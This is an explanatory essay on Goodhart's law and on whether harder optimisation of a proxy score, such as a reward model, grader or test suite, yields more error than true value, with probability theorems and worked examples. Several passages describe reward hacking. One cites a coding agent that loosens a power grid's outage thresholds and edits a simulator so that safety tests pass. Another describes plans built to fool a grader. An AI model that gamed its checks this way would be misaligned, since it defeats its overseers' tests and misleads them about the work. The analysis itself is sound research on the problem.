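# Whether stronger search increases a proxy's errors faster than it increases true value

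## Scores that are partly wrong, and what selecting on them yields

People who want the best of many options often cannot see directly how good each one is, so they rank the options by something they can measure. A university looking for good scientists counts citations. A company training an AI model rewards it for answers that another model scores highly. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is a useful warning, but it doesn't specify how bad the measure becomes, or whether searching harder on a bad measure still finds better options than searching less.

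People disagree about whether stronger search increases a proxy's errors faster than it increases true value. Some argue that a strong enough search always finds options that the proxy enormously overrates, so errors dominate however good the best options are. Others reply that a search strong enough to find those options can also find options that really are better. Both sides are making claims about how common extreme errors and extreme true values are, so assessing them takes a little probability theory.

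### Value, score and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the citation count as an example of a proxy, an imperfect measure of what someone wants. Nobody can write down a formula for being a good scientist, so hiring committees fall back on the count. Suppose a committee could know how many citations each candidate's work deserved. That number is the candidate's true value, V: how good the option is by the standard the searcher cares about. The committee sees only the actual count, the proxy score U. The difference between them is the proxy error X, so

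U = V + X.

If a scientist has 900 citations for work that deserved 300, the citation count has an error of 600. The error is positive when the proxy overrates an option and negative when it underrates one, as citation counts might for good work in a tiny field.

Some of X is luck, such as when a paper's subject happens to become fashionable. Some of it comes from exploits, which are options that score high because of a flaw in the proxy and not because they are good. For example, a group of authors can raise their citation counts by agreeing to cite one another.

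Writing U as V + X assumes nothing by itself, since X is defined as U − V. Claims about how V and X vary across candidates do require assumptions, which are hard to check because V usually can't be observed. Researchers who experiment with reward models (models trained to predict how people would rate an answer) therefore often use a stronger scoring model, called a gold reward model, to stand in for true value.

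### Two ways to search harder

Selection means drawing more candidates from a fixed source and keeping the highest scorer. Its simplest form is best-of-n, as when a committee reads n applications and keeps the candidate with the most citations. Directed search changes which candidates the source produces. For example, if a university announces that citations decide salaries, the candidates themselves change over time. In machine learning, directed search works through training, gradients or planning.

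The difference matters because each kind of search can affect a distribution's tail, the part that holds its extreme values, differently. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, e^(st) × P(X > t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every s > 0. All other distributions are light-tailed, including normal and exponential distributions and any distribution with an upper bound. Log-normal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed.

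Selecting from more candidates makes extreme ones more likely to appear, but it doesn't change the distribution they come from. Suppose one application in a million comes from a citation ring big enough to beat every honest candidate. A committee that reads 100 applications has a 0.01% chance of seeing one from the ring, and a committee that reads a million has a 63% chance. The winner's error can exceed t only if at least one of the n candidates has an error that large, so the probability is at most n times the probability for a single candidate. If the single-candidate probability shrinks exponentially as t grows, so does this bound, because n is a constant. Best-of-n can therefore make large errors far more likely, but for any given n it cannot turn a light-tailed error into a heavy-tailed one.

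No such bound applies to directed search, the only kind of search that can make a tail heavier. Wierman gives a simple mechanism in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*: the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, though neither factor is. The product exceeds x whenever both factors exceed √x, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially in √x, which is slower than exponentially in x. A process whose steps compound can therefore produce heavy tails from light-tailed variables. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that something similar happens with algorithms that modify their own environment, such as a recommender system that shapes the tastes of the users who rate it.

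They also simulated a small case in which the proxy underestimates how addictive users find the content they have already consumed. Across 100,000 candidate settings of the recommender, score and true value had a correlation of 0.8, so the proxy seemed decent. But the setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539. The search only selected among the candidates, so the large errors were already present in them. A feedback loop between the recommender and its users had caused those errors.

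Directed search can just as well shift a source towards better options or train an exploit away. We need evidence to tell which of these happens, because the definition allows any of them.

Search pressure is how hard someone is optimising a proxy, and it has no single unit. For selection, the natural unit is the number of candidates. For training, researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far the distribution has moved from where it started. The KL divergence is the sum, over outcomes x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q is the starting distribution and P is the new one. Search pressure can also be measured by the capability of the searcher.

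KL divergence can understate how much a search has changed the scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, some new distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a distribution can be made by putting a little extra probability on very high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^(−3). Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% increases the average by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

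### What a very high score implies

In the most favorable case, true quality and error both follow bell curves. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) considers trials of interventions where the quality of the intervention and the noise of the trial each have a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of a high measured result is then noise, so a result of 4 implies an expected quality of 2. The intervention with the best result is still the best choice, because expected quality rises by half a point for each point of measured result.

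Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why the two terms share the total so evenly. Normal tails thin out so fast that fewer than 1% of outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A large sum is therefore much more likely to come from two fairly large terms than from one enormous one.

With heavy tails, by contrast, a large sum usually comes from one large term. Wierman illustrates this with an imaginary poll of 50 students. If their heights add up to an unusually large total, many of them are probably tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity with about a million followers and the rest have ordinary counts. Most of the common heavy-tailed distributions behave like the follower counts. They are called subexponential, which means that as x grows, the chance that the sum of two independent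 draws exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single draw does. This is what one would expect if a large sum nearly always comes from one large draw.

Thomas and Kwa note that if V and X have equally heavy tails, a very high score is equally likely to be almost all value or almost all error. If X has the heavier tail, the odds shift towards error, and two theorems by Kwa and colleagues establish how far. The theorems model optimisation as conditioning, which means considering only the options whose score exceeds a threshold t, as t increases without limit. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent. Kwa and colleagues expect real proxies to violate this assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

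The pessimistic theorem covers heavy-tailed errors. Suppose V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor, meaning that for some p > 1

t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Then the expected V of options scoring above t returns to the baseline, the average V over the source. A committee that sets its citation threshold high enough selects scientists who are, on average, no better than scientists chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

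The optimistic theorem applies when the error X has a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. Precisely, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows. If the true value V also has a finite mean and no upper bound, the expected V of options scoring above t grows without limit, however thin V's tail is.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, gives a full proof of the pessimistic result, which splits the possible winners by their V. Winners with a hugely negative V need an even larger X to compensate, and there are too few of them to matter. Winners with an ordinary V need X to be about t, and X's tail is so flat there that needing t − 5 instead of t + 5 makes almost no difference to the probability. High V therefore gives almost no advantage within this group, and its average V is the baseline average.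 Winners in which V and X are both moderately large are rare, because large sums of this sort come from one large term. The remaining winners have a V close to t or above it. They are few, but each contributes about t or more to the total V, so their contribution vanishes only if they are rarer than the error-driven winners by more than a factor of t, which is why the result requires "more than a linear factor".

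The optimistic result holds because, for any level c, an option with V below c needs an X above t − c to be selected, while an option with V above c + 1 needs only an X above t − c − 1. As t grows, the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second falls to zero, so options worth less than c drop out, however high c is.

Neither theorem covers an exactly exponential error, whose tail is too heavy for the optimistic theorem and too light for the pessimistic one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out such a case, with the true value V uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so V also has an upper bound. In this case, harder selection raises V to a plateau, after which it neither raises nor lowers V.

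The independence of X and V also means that a higher V always makes a high score at least as likely. Selecting on the score may therefore bring the committee no improvement, but it never gives a lower expected V than a random draw.

### How much heavier the error tail has to be

Power laws illustrate the "linear factor". A distribution has tail index a when the chance of exceeding t falls like t^(−a), so a lower index means a heavier tail. Exceeding 200 is one-eighth as likely as exceeding 100 when the index is 3, and one-quarter as likely when it is 2.

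Let V have index a and X have index b, with b below a, so that errors have the heavier tail. Suppose for simplicity that the chances are exactly t^(−a) and t^(−b) for t above 1 (a scale of 1), and that a score above t always comes from one large term. Then:

- The chance of a score above t is about t^(−a) + t^(−b).
- The share of winners that owe their score to V is t^(−a) / (t^(−a) + t^(−b)), which for large t is close to t^(−(a−b)).
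- Those winners have an average V of t × a/(a − 1). All the others have roughly the baseline.

Multiplying the share by the size gives the value gained above the baseline, which scales as

t × t^(−(a−b)) = t^(1−(a−b)).

The gain grows with t when a − b < 1, because the exponent is then positive. It approaches a constant when a − b = 1 and falls to zero when a − b > 1.

In a hypothetical example with a = 3, the baseline V is 1.5, and a winner that scores 100 or more because of V has an average V of 150.

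| Tail index of the error, b | Winners led by error at t = 100 | Extra true value at t = 100 | Extra true value at t = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 91% | 13.6 | 149 |
| 2 | 99% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 0.15 | 0.015 |

For b = 2.5, the chance of a large V is one in a million and the chance of a large X is ten in a million, so one winner in eleven is the real thing, and 150/11 is 13.6. (Subtracting the baseline that this winner would have had anyway brings it down to 13.5, a correction too small to matter in the other rows.)

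In the b = 2.5 row, errors grow faster than true value, but true value still grows. As t rises from 100 to 10,000, the average winner's error rises from about 152 to roughly 16,500, while its gain in value grows about tenfold, from 13.5 to roughly 149. The ratio of error to value gain rises from 11 to 111, and the share of winners led by error rises from 91% to 99%. Showing that errors grow faster than value, or that nearly all top scorers are mistakes, is therefore not enough to show that harder search is useless. Harder search is useless only if the gap between the indices is 1 or more.

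Searching with the proxy is wasteful. In the b = 2.5 row, about one candidate in 91,000 scores above 100. A committee that could see V directly and kept the best one in 91,000 would get an average V of about 67, compared with 15 when it selects by proxy score. In the b = 1.5 row, one candidate in 1,000 scores above 100. High scores take less search to find when the errors are heavy-tailed, so a high score is poor evidence of how much search was done.

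Insurance mathematicians have proved the same threshold. When two people pool their losses, one way to split a large bill is to charge each of them the loss they would be expected to have caused, given the total. In *Conditional expectations given the sum of independent random variables*, Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert (2025) studied the share of the person whose losses have the lighter tail. As the total grows, that share falls back to the person's ordinary average if the tail indices differ by more than 1, and grows without limit if they differ by less than 1. At a difference of exactly 1, the outcome depends on finer details of the two tails. For a = 3 and b = 2 as above, their formula gives a limit of the baseline plus 1.5, which matches the middle row. They condition on the exact total, whereas Kwa and colleagues condition on exceeding a threshold, which changes some constants but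 not the exponent. They add that once the indices differ by more than 2, a different effect dominates and the gain shrinks as 1/t, more slowly than the simple formula implies.

A sign error makes one published result appear to contradict this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also analyse a power-law value with a power-law error, and they conclude that score and value become negatively correlated among the top scorers as soon as the error has the heavier tail, even when the gap is less than 1. Their formula contains a constant that they take to be positive throughout, but working through the algebra gives it the sign of the gap minus 1. With the sign corrected, the correlation stays positive up to a gap of 1 and turns negative beyond it, which agrees with the other results.

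When the gap does exceed 1, true value first rises with the score and then falls back. Denuit and colleagues give an argument for why it must. Averaged over all scores, the expected V has to equal the baseline. If expected V started at zero and only climbed towards the baseline, it would be below the baseline at every score, and so would its average. It therefore has to rise above the baseline and come down again. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true value falls.

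*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) gives an everyday example from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different users. A measured improvement of 2% is persuasive, but one of 50% most likely means that somebody set the experiment up wrongly. Sampling noise in such a test is close to normal, and the effects of real changes have fatter tails, so a huge result would be good news if noise were the only source of error. But the error also includes mistakes in running the experiment, which have even fatter tails than real effects and account for nearly all of the error at the extremes.

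How strong selection must be before it does harm varies a lot. In one of Denuit and colleagues' examples, expected true value peaks at the 91st percentile of the total, which almost any search can reach. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, where the error is small to begin with, harm sets in only when the search keeps about one option in four million. A correct theorem about the limit can therefore be irrelevant to a search that stops at a thousand candidates.

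### What the evidence has to settle

None of this shows which row of the table, if any, describes a real search. No real proxy has an infinite tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, and therefore a largest error. They count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it gets large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range. Measurements are needed to tell whether the errors of the reward models in use meet both conditions.

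The correlation between score and value across ordinary candidates is the easiest thing to measure, but it gives little information about the tail, where strong search ends up. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

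In a toy model from Kwa and colleagues, an AI system can adjust the true quality of its responses, how often it produces an exploit, and how much each exploit inflates the proxy score. A limit on KL divergence restricts how much the system can change overall. It can still raise its average score within that limit by making its exploits more severe, but it must then produce fewer of them or let quality slip. Once the score is already high, letting quality slip lowers it much less than producing fewer exploits would.

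For any real search, one therefore has to measure how often it encounters exploits, how large their errors are, and how much true value the search adds. The size of the errors matters mainly because it determines which exploits outrank the honest options. In the independent model, an exploit that wins by a thousand points does no more harm than one that wins by a single point, since either way the searcher gets an ordinary option instead of a good one. The added value is the easiest of the three to overlook. A researcher who audited the winners in the b = 2.5 row at a threshold of 100 would find that 91% of them won because of error, and could easily miss that the average winner was ten times as good as a random draw.

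## The argument that stronger search makes the errors heavy-tailed

Selecting harder from a fixed source can't turn a light-tailed error into a heavy-tailed one, so this argument depends on searches that change what the source produces. People who believe it usually state only part of it. Assembled from several of them, it goes like this:

1. People check a proxy on ordinary options, and it ranks those well.
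2. The space of possible options is far larger than the part they checked, and it contains rare options that the proxy badly overrates.
3. A stronger search comes across more of these options, and a search that learns or plans can construct them.
4. Real value is expensive, but an exploit that adds a thousand points may cost no more than one that adds ten. Whatever limits V therefore doesn't limit X.
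5. The error can therefore be light-tailed when someone samples options at random and heavy-tailed among the options that a strong search produces. The top scorers are then exploits, regardless of how value is distributed.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI models exploit their training rewards, describes the usual pattern, in which high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

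*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a prompt in one of three ways. Two ordinary answers each appear 49% of the time. One has a quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. A strange third answer appears 2% of the time, with a quality of 0.4 and a score of 0.64. Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the model's answers. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74, but a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer gives the third one, with a quality of 0.4.

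### Who holds it, and why

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the idea that a powerful search selects options whose proxy score exceeds their true value. *Goodhart's Curse* builds on a simpler effect, the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

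The effect is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five others each lose $20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. If the errors are normally distributed, choosing the highest estimate picks a losing action about 90% of the time, so the search ends up where the proxy is least reliable. A more capable AI system searches a larger space, so it can find smaller loopholes. But *Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody had written out convincing conditions for the effect, and it mentions the bell-curve case as an exception.

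Thomas Kwa, who helped prove the conditioning theorems, expects errors to have heavier tails than true value by default. In an online discussion, Kwa gave two reasons. Goodhart's law is very common in practice, and most metrics keep working only because people notice and repair them when they stop tracking what matters. Systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) also often exploit their rewards, and often reach very high scores that way. Kwa also expects errors to depend on value, so the outcome depends mostly on how good the most overrated options are, and Kwa doubts that an option people overrated by ten trillion points would be especially good.

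Kwa's two points are reasons to expect exploits to be common and sometimes huge, but they don't show whether the errors have a heavier tail than true value. The other person in the discussion expected both tails to be extremely heavy, and about equally heavy, which Kwa's points don't rule out.

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, with Garrett Baker, made a more detailed case for the third step. Suppose an AI system has an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor chooses plans only by their grade, a plan that makes diamonds has no advantage over one that tricks the grader into predicting them. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so Turner expects that for any grader people can build, some plan will fool it. Even a panel of humans with thousands of years to think could fail, because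 some long sequence of actions might impair their judgement. Turner isn't reassured by making the grader smarter along with the actor. Checking a plan is normally easier than inventing one, but that advantage may disappear when the plan is designed to fool the grader using knowledge of how it works.

Turner sees this as a reason not to build agents that way. An agent that wants diamonds, rather than high grades for diamond plans, has no motive to look for plans that would fool it about diamonds. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it has a motive to avoid such plans, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds. It will still make mistakes, just as a researcher in a bad mood might pass over the best of three projects. But researchers don't search through all possible project descriptions for the one that would most distort their judgement.

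Turner's argument is about how an agent makes decisions, which Turner explicitly distinguishes from using a grader to train one. Whether a trained system inherits the grader's flaws is also disputed. One critic imagined a grader that overvalues blue diamonds. A system trained on its grades might learn to value blueness, and then paint diamonds blue when it finds some blue paint. A defender replied that a system learns only from situations it reached in training, so a flaw it never encountered doesn't affect what it learns. If the defender is right, the danger depends on how widely training explores, and a stronger search usually explores more.

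### One exploit in 10,000 drafts

A simple example shows how much damage the first three steps can do without the other two. Suppose a model writes drafts whose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores every draft correctly except for one in 10,000, which is an exploit that scores 20 but has a true value of 0. Someone draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

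The chance that n drafts contain no exploit is 0.9999^n. If any draft contains an exploit, it wins, because only about one honest draft in 10^88 scores above 20. Otherwise, the best honest draft wins. With 10,000 drafts, the chance of no exploit is 37% and the best honest draft has an average value of 3.85, so the winner's average value is 0.37 × 3.85, or about 1.4.

| Drafts | Chance that an exploit wins | Average V of the winner | Average V if someone removed the exploits |
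| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 4.4 |

True value peaks at around 900 drafts, but the average winning score keeps rising, from 4.8 at 1,000 drafts to 14 at 10,000 and 20 at 100,000. A researcher who checked the proxy on 1,000 random drafts would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit and concluding that the proxy was perfect.

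A cluster of exploits far above the honest scores is enough to make the search fail, even though the error in this example never exceeds 20 and is therefore light-tailed in the strict sense. The limit is misleading here too. Honest value has no upper bound, so the average value of the winner eventually grows without limit as drafts are added, but it takes about 10^88 drafts for an honest one to beat 20. If the exploits scored 5 instead, ten million drafts would have a 94% chance of containing an honest one that beats them.

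The advice in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* to optimise at full speed when the error is light-tailed assumes that error and value are independent. They aren't independent here, because every exploit has a value of 0. Suppose instead that an exploit were a phrase that adds 20 points to any draft, good or bad. Then about ten of 100,000 drafts would contain the phrase, and the search would pick the best of those ten, whose value would average about 1.5. With a million drafts, that average would rise to about 2.5. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an exploit replaces good work or can accompany it.

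### How training can thicken a tail

The fifth step is the stronger claim that the search itself turns a light tail into a heavy one. This is possible, and a common training method provides an exact example. Developers often train a model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best distribution for this goal is the starting one with each output's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Kwa and colleagues use this result in their proofs. A lower β means a stronger search.

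Suppose the true value V is standard normal, and the error X is independent of V with a density proportional to x^(−4) × e^(−x) for x above 1. The error is light-tailed and exceeds 10 about once in 26 million outputs. Training with β = 1 multiplies the error's density by a factor proportional to e^x, which cancels the e^(−x) and leaves a power law proportional to x^(−4), with tail index 3. The error now exceeds 10 once in a thousand outputs, while the average V rises from 0 to 1. If β is below 1, no best distribution exists, because the model can raise its objective without limit by making the errors larger.

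Training doesn't make every light-tailed error heavy-tailed. If X is normal, the same training shifts its average without changing its shape. If V and X also have equal variances, they rise by the same amount however low β gets. Training produces a heavy tail in the first case because, before training, the probability of an error fell only exponentially with its size.

A measurement on ordinary outputs could easily fail to distinguish these cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. To study heavy tails, the paper had to add them to the training signal. This observation is consistent with the fifth step, which allows a light tail under ordinary sampling, but it is equally consistent with there being no problem.

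### Proofs about tails and dependence

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and value falls to about zero among the proxy's top scorers, so that searching harder is useless. They call it strong when that correlation turns negative, so that searching harder does harm.

With normal value and normal error, the law is very weak. If the error is a tenth as spread out as the value, score and value stay clearly correlated until the search keeps only about one option in 5 × 10^21. With a bounded value and a power-law error, the law is strong. Power-law errors that exceed a threshold do so by an average amount proportional to the threshold. With a tail index of 3, errors above 100 average 150, and errors above 99 average 148.5. To score at least 100, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 100, and an option worth 1 needs at least 99. Among options that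 reach that score, those worth 0 therefore average 150 points and those worth 1 average 149.5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that errors could be heavy-tailed even if no score is ever extreme. The error X is the score U minus the true value V, so an option that gets an ordinary score but causes a disaster worth minus a million has an error of about a million. If value has a heavy lower tail, the error then has a heavy upper tail. They call this discussion speculative, because such an error clearly depends on value and most of their theorems assume that it doesn't.

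The one theorem that allows the error to depend on true value gives the worst result. The proxy's error in this theorem averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a thicker tail for worse options. Selecting hard enough on this proxy drives expected true value down without limit. Testing whether the proxy is unbiased for both good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

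When error and value are dependent, a heavier error tail isn't always worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which value is always positive and averages 1, and low-value options tend to have larger errors. When the score is ten times the smallest possible error, the expected value of the top scorers is about 1/100 if the error's tail index is 2, and about 1/1,000 if it is 3, which means a lighter tail. Expected value is lower with the lighter tail because an error of that size is then stronger evidence that the option has low value. They also find that when value and error are both normal and value has the larger variance, true value still rises with stronger search even if the two are dependent.

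Even normally distributed errors can cause trouble if their size depends on true value in a less regular way. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value V is standard normal and the score equals V, except when V is between −1 and 1, where the score includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an option really worth more than 6. They say that the average V of options scoring above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because within the mediocre range a higher V still makes a high score more likely. Their point still holds, since true value stops improving even though the error is light-tailed at every level of V.

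*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results to general-purpose AI and treats strong optimisation as a search that keeps a fraction of options that shrinks toward zero. This description fits best-of-n sampling better than it fits training.

### Catastrophe without heavy tails

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a pessimistic result for a setting where true value always lies between −1 and 1. In this setting, a designer gives an agent a fixed rule for scoring outcomes. The agent knows how the world works and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

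They compare this agent with two baselines. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot that is controlled by a random neural network and falls over, doing neither good nor harm. The second is highly capable but maximises a scoring rule unrelated to what the designer wants, so it could rearrange the whole world into something worthless. They call an outcome catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold T, set between the expected values of the two baselines.

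Their main theorem bounds how much information the scoring rule must contain about the designer's preferences if the agent is to stay above T:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(T, B)

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. B is the second baseline's average value plus half its standard deviation, and KL(T, B) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and B.

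A simplified case shows where the 1/p comes from. Suppose the world is in one of a million possible states, each with a different set of attainable outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome it can attain, so the rule has to rank a safe outcome first among the attainable ones in every state, and getting each state right takes information.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the list of such tricks is too long to write down in advance.

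The size of the bound depends on the inputs. With T = 0.5, B = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less text than a typical novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own formula, the number of bits needed to point to a safe outcome depends only on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a hundred is safe, pointing to one takes fewer than 7 bits, however long its full description is. Terabytes are necessary only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare, because random sensor readings don't describe a working power grid, but this is an assumption about how value is distributed.

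The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer from one bad outcome that similar ones are bad. It assumes too that what is good is independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption by grouping outcomes into cells that share a value. They argue that the factor 1/p stays just as large if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome were attainable independently of the others, the factor would be much smaller. With p at one in a million and ten million outcomes in a cell, at least one would almost certainly be attainable, and the factor would fall from a million to about 1. How much a designer must specify therefore depends on whether an agent that can't reach one good outcome can usually reach another of the same kind.

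They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the information in the scoring rule, some rule within that limit beats the uninformed baseline if the designer restrains the search enough. This resembles the table of drafts, where a moderate search beat both weak and strong ones. The theorem covers only fixed scoring rules, not ones the designer keeps correcting. Kwa also allows that errors might stay smaller than value when the rule keeps being corrected.

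### Whether the distribution of value matters

The first four steps don't justify the last words of the fifth, "regardless of how value is distributed". If the exploits stay the same but honest value follows a power law with tail index 3 and a scale of 1, one honest draft in 8,000 beats a score of 20, so such drafts are slightly more common than exploits. The winner's average value is then about 13 at 1,000 drafts, 26 at 10,000 and 63 at 100,000. The exploits reduce that value by about a tenth at 10,000 drafts and by almost nothing at 100,000. When value was normally distributed, the same exploits reduced the winner's value to zero.

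A defender of the argument would reply, citing the fourth step, that a stronger search would find exploits scoring far more than 20. But then the power-law criterion applies, and true value falls back to the baseline only if the tail index of the errors is lower than that of value by more than 1. We can't infer how quickly larger exploits become rarer from the fact that exploits exist and that real value doesn't limit their scores. If the two tails are about equally heavy, as Kwa's interlocutor expected, errors can dominate many of the top scores while true value keeps rising.

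Even a large enough gap may not matter for a search of realistic size. Suppose value has a tail index of 3, and one draft in 10,000 contains an independent exploit whose size has a tail index of 1.5. The gap is 1.5, so the average true value of the kept drafts eventually returns to the baseline. But it starts to fall only when the search keeps fewer than about one draft in 130 million, and by then it has reached about 370.

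That calculation assumes that the frequency of exploits stays fixed, but directed search may change it. If training made exploits a thousand times more common, so that one draft in ten contained one, harm would begin when the search kept roughly one draft in a hundred. Training could also make good drafts more common, which would delay the harm. The pessimistic argument depends on training favouring exploits over good drafts, and none of its five steps establishes that.

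## The counterargument that stronger search also finds better solutions

A model that knows enough about programming to find a hole in a test suite probably also knows enough to write better programs. The pessimistic argument leaves this out, because it considers how stronger search affects exploits but treats the legitimate solutions as fixed. The counterargument has several versions that rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

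### A stronger model with more exploits

In the earlier example, one draft in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 20 and is worth nothing. Suppose a stronger model writes the drafts. Its drafts that aren't exploits are worth 2 more on average, but it produces exploits ten times as often.

| Drafts | Average V of the winner, weaker model | Average V of the winner, stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
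| 10 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

With 100 drafts, the stronger model has a 90% chance of producing no exploit, and its best honest draft averages 4.5. With 1,000 drafts, that chance falls to 37%. The weaker model overtakes it at about 560 drafts.

The stronger model's highest average value is better (4.1 against 2.9), but it occurs at around 80 drafts instead of 900. Someone who upgraded from the weaker model and kept using 900 drafts would see the average value fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Capability and the number of drafts are both forms of search pressure, so here, when one increases, the other should decrease.

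If the searcher can choose the number of drafts freely, the upgrade is well worth making. Exploits would have to become about 190 times as common before the stronger model's best result fell below the weaker model's. But choosing the right number requires some idea of how common exploits are, and the searcher can't get that from the winning scores, because they keep rising whether exploits are common or rare.

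Data from real models support the claim that search finds better solutions, but the selection step can then lose most of them. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, attempts the same maths problems many times, at least one attempt is right on 98% of the problems. Picking the most common answer gets only about 43% of the problems right.

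Iyengar also derives how often selection succeeds on a given problem when a checker simply passes or fails each answer. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, τ the chance that a right answer passes, and f the chance that a wrong one does. If someone draws n answers and submits a random one of those that pass, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

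As n grows, the chance of success rises towards a/s, the share of passing answers that are right. More attempts can't raise that chance above a/s, but they can't lower it either.

A better model can raise the limit on how accurate search can get. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying ability write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks. They checked the solutions with the tasks' ordinary tests and used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which were actually correct. Among the programs that passed the ordinary tests, weaker models had a larger share that were wrong. Several weak models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

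Iyengar found on three coding benchmarks that wrong programs pass more often when a more capable model wrote them. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem opposed. Suppose right programs always pass, a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. Then 81% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its passing programs are still more reliable.

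However, these models were only sampled. If developers train a model to pass the tests, the share of its wrong programs that pass could rise much faster than its ability.

### Limiting how high a score can go

A pass/fail check is an extreme case of a bounded score. Capping scores seems like an obvious remedy for exploits, because an exploit can then tie with good options but not outrank them.

In the drafts example with the weaker model, suppose the grader reports every score above 3 as 3, and the searcher picks at random among ties. About one honest draft in 740 is worth 3 or more, while about one draft in 10,000 is an exploit. With a very large number of drafts, the winner is honest 93% of the time and has an average value of 3.1, compared with zero without the cap.

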